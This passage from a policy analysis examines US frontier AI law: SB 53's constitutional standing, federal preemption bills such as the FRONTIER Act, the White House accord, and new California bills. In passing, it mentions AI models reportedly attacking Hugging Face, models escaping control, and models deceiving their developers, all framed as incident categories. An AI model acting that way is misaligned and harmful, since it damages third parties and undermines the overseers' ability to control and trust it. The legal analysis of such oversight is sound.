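In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers that could apply to deals with no Illinois shareholders. The opinion in *Ross* distinguished such laws, which directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, from laws that merely affect other states. The hypothetical Texas company could use that distinction, but it would probably win an exemption for itself without defeating the whole law. A California court might also avoid the problem by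 presuming that legislators did not intend to regulate conduct entirely outside the state. Nearly all the companies now subject to SB 53 operate or sell their models in California, so they could not make this argument. New York's law avoids the problem because it covers only models with some connection to the state.

SB 53 holds a developer to its own framework but does not otherwise regulate how the developer trains a model in Texas. A mandatory safety standard for every model would regulate development far more directly, so the baseline standards that California is considering would face a stronger Commerce Clause challenge than SB 53.

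In February 2025 the trial judge in the case over California's climate disclosure laws dismissed business groups' claim that the state was unlawfully regulating beyond its borders. Those laws cover far more companies than SB 53 does, and many of those companies are based outside California.

The Commerce Clause does not currently block state laws that require developers to publish safety information. A court could rule otherwise in a future case, but only if the challenger proved a burden much heavier than current estimates suggest or the case involved a developer with almost no connection to the state.

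## What would a national standard leave to the states?

Unlike the president's order, an act of Congress could override the state laws. The states' role would then depend on whether the act set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage. A ceiling stops states from requiring anything beyond the federal rule.

Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does. New York could still enforce its 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. Congress can also bar state rules without setting a federal one, which would leave the subject unregulated. The preemption attempts of 2025 came close to that.

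### Attempts to block state laws

The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill would have covered far more than frontier safety. It would have broadly restricted state laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while allowing laws that facilitate AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

Supporters of the moratorium on state AI laws kept rewriting it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee tied it to broadband funding amid concerns that the original version broke the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions with little bearing on the budget out of reconciliation bills. A later compromise cut the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

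Republicans then dropped a similar provision from the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". The AI provisions in the bill that Congress passed covered how military and intelligence agencies assess and use the technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

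In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would also keep control over zoning and their own use of AI. But the White House says they should not regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Much of SB 53 concerns development, so that part would be left to the federal government.

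### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Sponsors publish such drafts to collect criticism before they introduce a bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) takes much of its disclosure section from SB 53. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a framework covering nearly the same topics. They would also have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

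The draft defines an incident very differently from SB 53, though. A theft of model weights, a loss of control or a failure of safeguards would count even if it caused no death, injury or damage. Under this definition, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the draft does not list deception of the developer, the only kind of incident that SB 53 covers without requiring harm.

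The ban on false statements is weaker than California's because it covers only false statements a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in SB 53, but each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted 30 days could cost $30 million.

Licensed private auditors would examine each large developer every six months. Like the Illinois auditors, they would check whether the company complied with the law, but they would also judge whether its precautions were adequate. Under the draft, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law in force or about to take effect contains a comparable test.

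It is unclear what would happen if a developer failed that test. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) noted that the center could penalise a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

In exchange for these federal duties, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Development means what a developer does before deployment, including training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Under the draft, states could still enforce laws that apply to business generally and laws about what happens once a model is deployed. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue under the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take precedence.

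Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

A national standard would affect some parts of SB 53 more than others. California would almost certainly lose its framework requirement, which is mostly about how a company tests and protects models before release. It could argue that the transparency report requirement survives because developers publish the report at deployment, but the report's risk summaries describe tests done before then. A state could probably still require incident reports about models in public use, but an escape by an unreleased model looks more like part of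 development.

The draft might also affect other state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a state could probably keep a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but was less sure if the law required changes to a model's training. Bullock found no existing preemption statute that uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have little precedent to follow. He would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with equivalent federal ones, but he thought the draft's preemption was too broad for that and opposed passing it as written.

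### The FRONTIER Act's change from ceiling to floor

Obernolte and Trahan, with four cosponsors, introduced a shorter bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It keeps the draft's disclosure and auditing parts but changes many details.

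Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The bill restores SB 53's incident category for deception, and developers would still have to report a loss of control or a theft of model weights even if it caused no harm. A company that redacted a published document would have to send the government the full version, which California does not require.

The bill also replaces the $500 million revenue threshold, so that its main duties would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, welcomed this change because the draft would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue. These developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The largest, which the analysis put at roughly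 five companies, would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their precautions were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

For the first time, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

The July bill narrowed the preemption to three subjects that form the core of SB 53: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. California would lose its framework requirement, its incident reports and the risk summaries in its transparency reports, although it could perhaps still require developers to list a model's supported languages. California might argue that its existing duties are not the "new substantive obligations" that the bill bars, but the sponsors' summary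 lists SB 53 among the laws the bill would displace, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they are not among the three preempted subjects. Their survival matters because the sponsors left the draft's federal whistleblower protections out of the bill.

The preemption in the July text would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office.

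The second problem could last much longer. *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that the preemption does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. Given the Ninth Circuit's recent rulings, a court could realistically strike down the federal disclosure rules as compelled speech. The ban on state rules could then remain, and the July bill has no three-year limit to end it.

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws, so states could exceed its requirements. It still sets no binding federal safety standards.

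### The Schiff bill and the SAFE AI Act

Two other proposals would give the federal government more control over developers without taking power from the states. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until then SB 53 and the other state laws would remain the main binding rules on disclosure.

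| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Federal power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Licensed private auditors | None comparable to the July bill's | Barred for three years if they specifically regulate development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors, licensed ones for the largest developers | Emergency orders | Barred on disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
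| FRONTIER Act, revised November | Evaluations under a Commerce Department regulator | Yes | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a Commerce Department regulator | Approval needed before release | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes, along with limits on capability growth | Allowed |

Under any of the last three proposals, a developer would still have to publish the framework and transparency report that SB 53 requires and send incident reports to California. Some of these duties might add little to the federal ones.

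None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills after that.

### The White House accord

While Congress debated, the administration obtained promises from AI companies. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

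On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

A year earlier, the administration had drafted an order that dismissed the worries behind SB 53 as speculative. Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June the White House set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Ten days later it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

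The White House now asks developers for several of the same things as the state laws. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their internal governance makes staff follow the framework, which is close to the purpose of the safety team and internal controls that the White House asks for. The White House also asks for outside auditors, which goes further than California or New York and comes a year earlier than Illinois's requirement. The administration's remaining objection seems to be less about whether developers should take these precautions than about which government, if any, should require them.

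A voluntary promise is much easier to break than a legal requirement. If a company has no auditor on January 1, no court can fine it for breaking the accord, whereas Illinois will be able to seek a penalty from a company that skips its audit. A company could also narrow its promise without telling anyone, while SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework. The Illinois law can also compel a company to publish what its auditor found, which a voluntary accord cannot do.

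The federal government can pressure companies in other ways, as the Fable 5 episode showed. Few companies would want to offend an administration that can restrict their products. But such pressure depends on the president's priorities, and companies have no clear rule to follow or process for appealing.

State law could make parts of the accord enforceable. For now, SB 53 may be the surest way to hold companies to their promise to hire an auditor, although federal policy opposes it. If a developer wrote that promise into its frontier AI framework, SB 53 would require the developer to keep it. A developer that lied about its auditor's findings on catastrophic risk could also violate California's ban on misleading statements.

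### How a state can accept a federal standard

California, New York and Illinois anticipated that Congress or a federal agency might eventually adopt rules like theirs. Their federal-equivalence clauses let a developer follow a federal rule in place of a state one, in a process that Morrison Foerster describes in three steps:

1. A state agency identifies a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
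2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The state treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets the federal standard. If it fails to, it has violated state law.

Under the third step, a state can still punish a company that chose the federal route. The first step lets the state decide what counts as equivalent. California could accept either the July bill's 72-hour reporting deadline or the June draft's 15-day one. New York could easily accept the July deadline, but it would have trouble calling 15 days equivalent to its own 72 hours.

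California and New York probably limited their clauses to incident reports because duplication would be most wasteful there. A company can post one framework for everybody, but it would have to describe the same incident to several governments during an emergency. California also had little reason in 2025 to expect a federal framework rule it would consider good enough.

Illinois extended its clause to frameworks and audits. A yearly audit is probably the most expensive duty in any of the three laws, and paying two auditors to check the same company would be hard to justify. Illinois lawmakers also wrote their bill in 2026, when a federal auditing system had come to seem more plausible.

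The White House accord probably doesn't qualify in any of the states. A state can recognise federal guidance only if the guidance sets requirements at least roughly as strict as the state's own, and a voluntary accord sets none.

These clauses are useful only if Congress adopts a floor or does not mention preemption, because a ceiling would already have removed the state duty. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses may also help states in court by reducing the conflicts with federal law that could lead a judge to find state laws implicitly preempted.

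### The case for one national rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors mainly argue that it would avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Lori Trahan's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the July bill would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for applying one coherent standard to a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone.

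Because the three existing laws overlap so much, this argument is stronger as a warning about the future.

Bullock makes a better argument for federal action, based on what governments can do. Advanced AI may soon require serious regulation for national security reasons, and only the federal government has the money, expertise and authority to provide it. Building a competent agency takes years, so Congress should start before an emergency.

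Bullock uses the Illinois audits as an example. Because developers will choose and pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke the licences of those that were too close to the industry.

Rules could also improve what companies publish. Bullock describes xAI's framework under SB 53 as cursory and thinks California has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality standard for such documents.

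The weakness is that the Commerce Department might not do this well. Bullock noted that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill gives the new regulator no money and no power to demand documents during an investigation, and lets the secretary appoint its head without Senate confirmation.

Bullock's argument supports a federal floor just as well as a ceiling, because Commerce can build expertise while California keeps its own law. He called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it.

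### The case for state action

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the June draft would have made the current minimum in state law a federal maximum while the technology was changing quickly. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Roll Call quoted both men.

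The 2025 ban failed Steinhauser's test because it offered no comparable federal protection. The July bill comes much closer. It is stricter than SB 53 on incident deadlines, audits and penalties, but it drops whistleblower protection and would leave a period with no framework duty before the federal one began.

The record so far favours the states, because Congress has enacted no disclosure law of its own. Federal legislators have also benefited from the states' work. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copy SB 53 almost word for word, and SB 53 would not exist if Congress had passed the 2025 ban.

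Both sides have spent heavily. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a report on the 2025 bill, cites a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. It describes Carson's group as the dominant one on the states' side, with money from donor networks focused on AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. In June 2026 the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state legislation.

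Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, is on the other side. It began in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Carson helped found a rival network, Public First, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm in February 2026.

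### California's new bills

In December 2026, on the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that go far beyond disclosure. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring both bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to oversee large frontier developers. The Office of Emergency Services, which now mainly receives reports, could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

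Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, focuses on companies that use AI to speed up AI research. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The state could limit the computing power devoted to frontier research, delay the internal use of models that automate that research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to reducing risks.

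Newsweek noted that the June draft of the Great American AI Act could conflict with some of these requirements. The authority left to the states would depend heavily on which federal text Congress chose.

| California proposal | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | Floor proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-assigned evaluators (AB 1) | Barred before deployment | Probably barred as outside auditing | Allowed |
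| Orders to suspend a model (AB 1) | Barred for training; unclear after release | Possibly allowed | Allowed |
| Monthly reports on computing power (SB 27) | Probably barred | Probably barred as risk disclosure | Allowed |
| Limits on computing power for research (SB 27) | Probably barred | Possibly allowed | Allowed |

The July bill would bar state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but its text does not clearly bar a state from limiting research or shutting a model down. California could keep these harsher powers but lose the milder ones that would give it the evidence it needs.

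The new bills also strengthen the argument for a national rule. A monthly report that only California requires, or a limit on research that other states reject, would create the patchwork of state laws that critics have mostly only predicted so far. A limit on a company's research would affect its work for customers everywhere, unlike a framework posted on a website.

Supporters of the bills think waiting for Congress is riskier. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks AI systems could begin fully improving themselves in 2027, though he considers this very uncertain. If Congress passed the June draft that year, its ban on state laws about model development would last until 2030.
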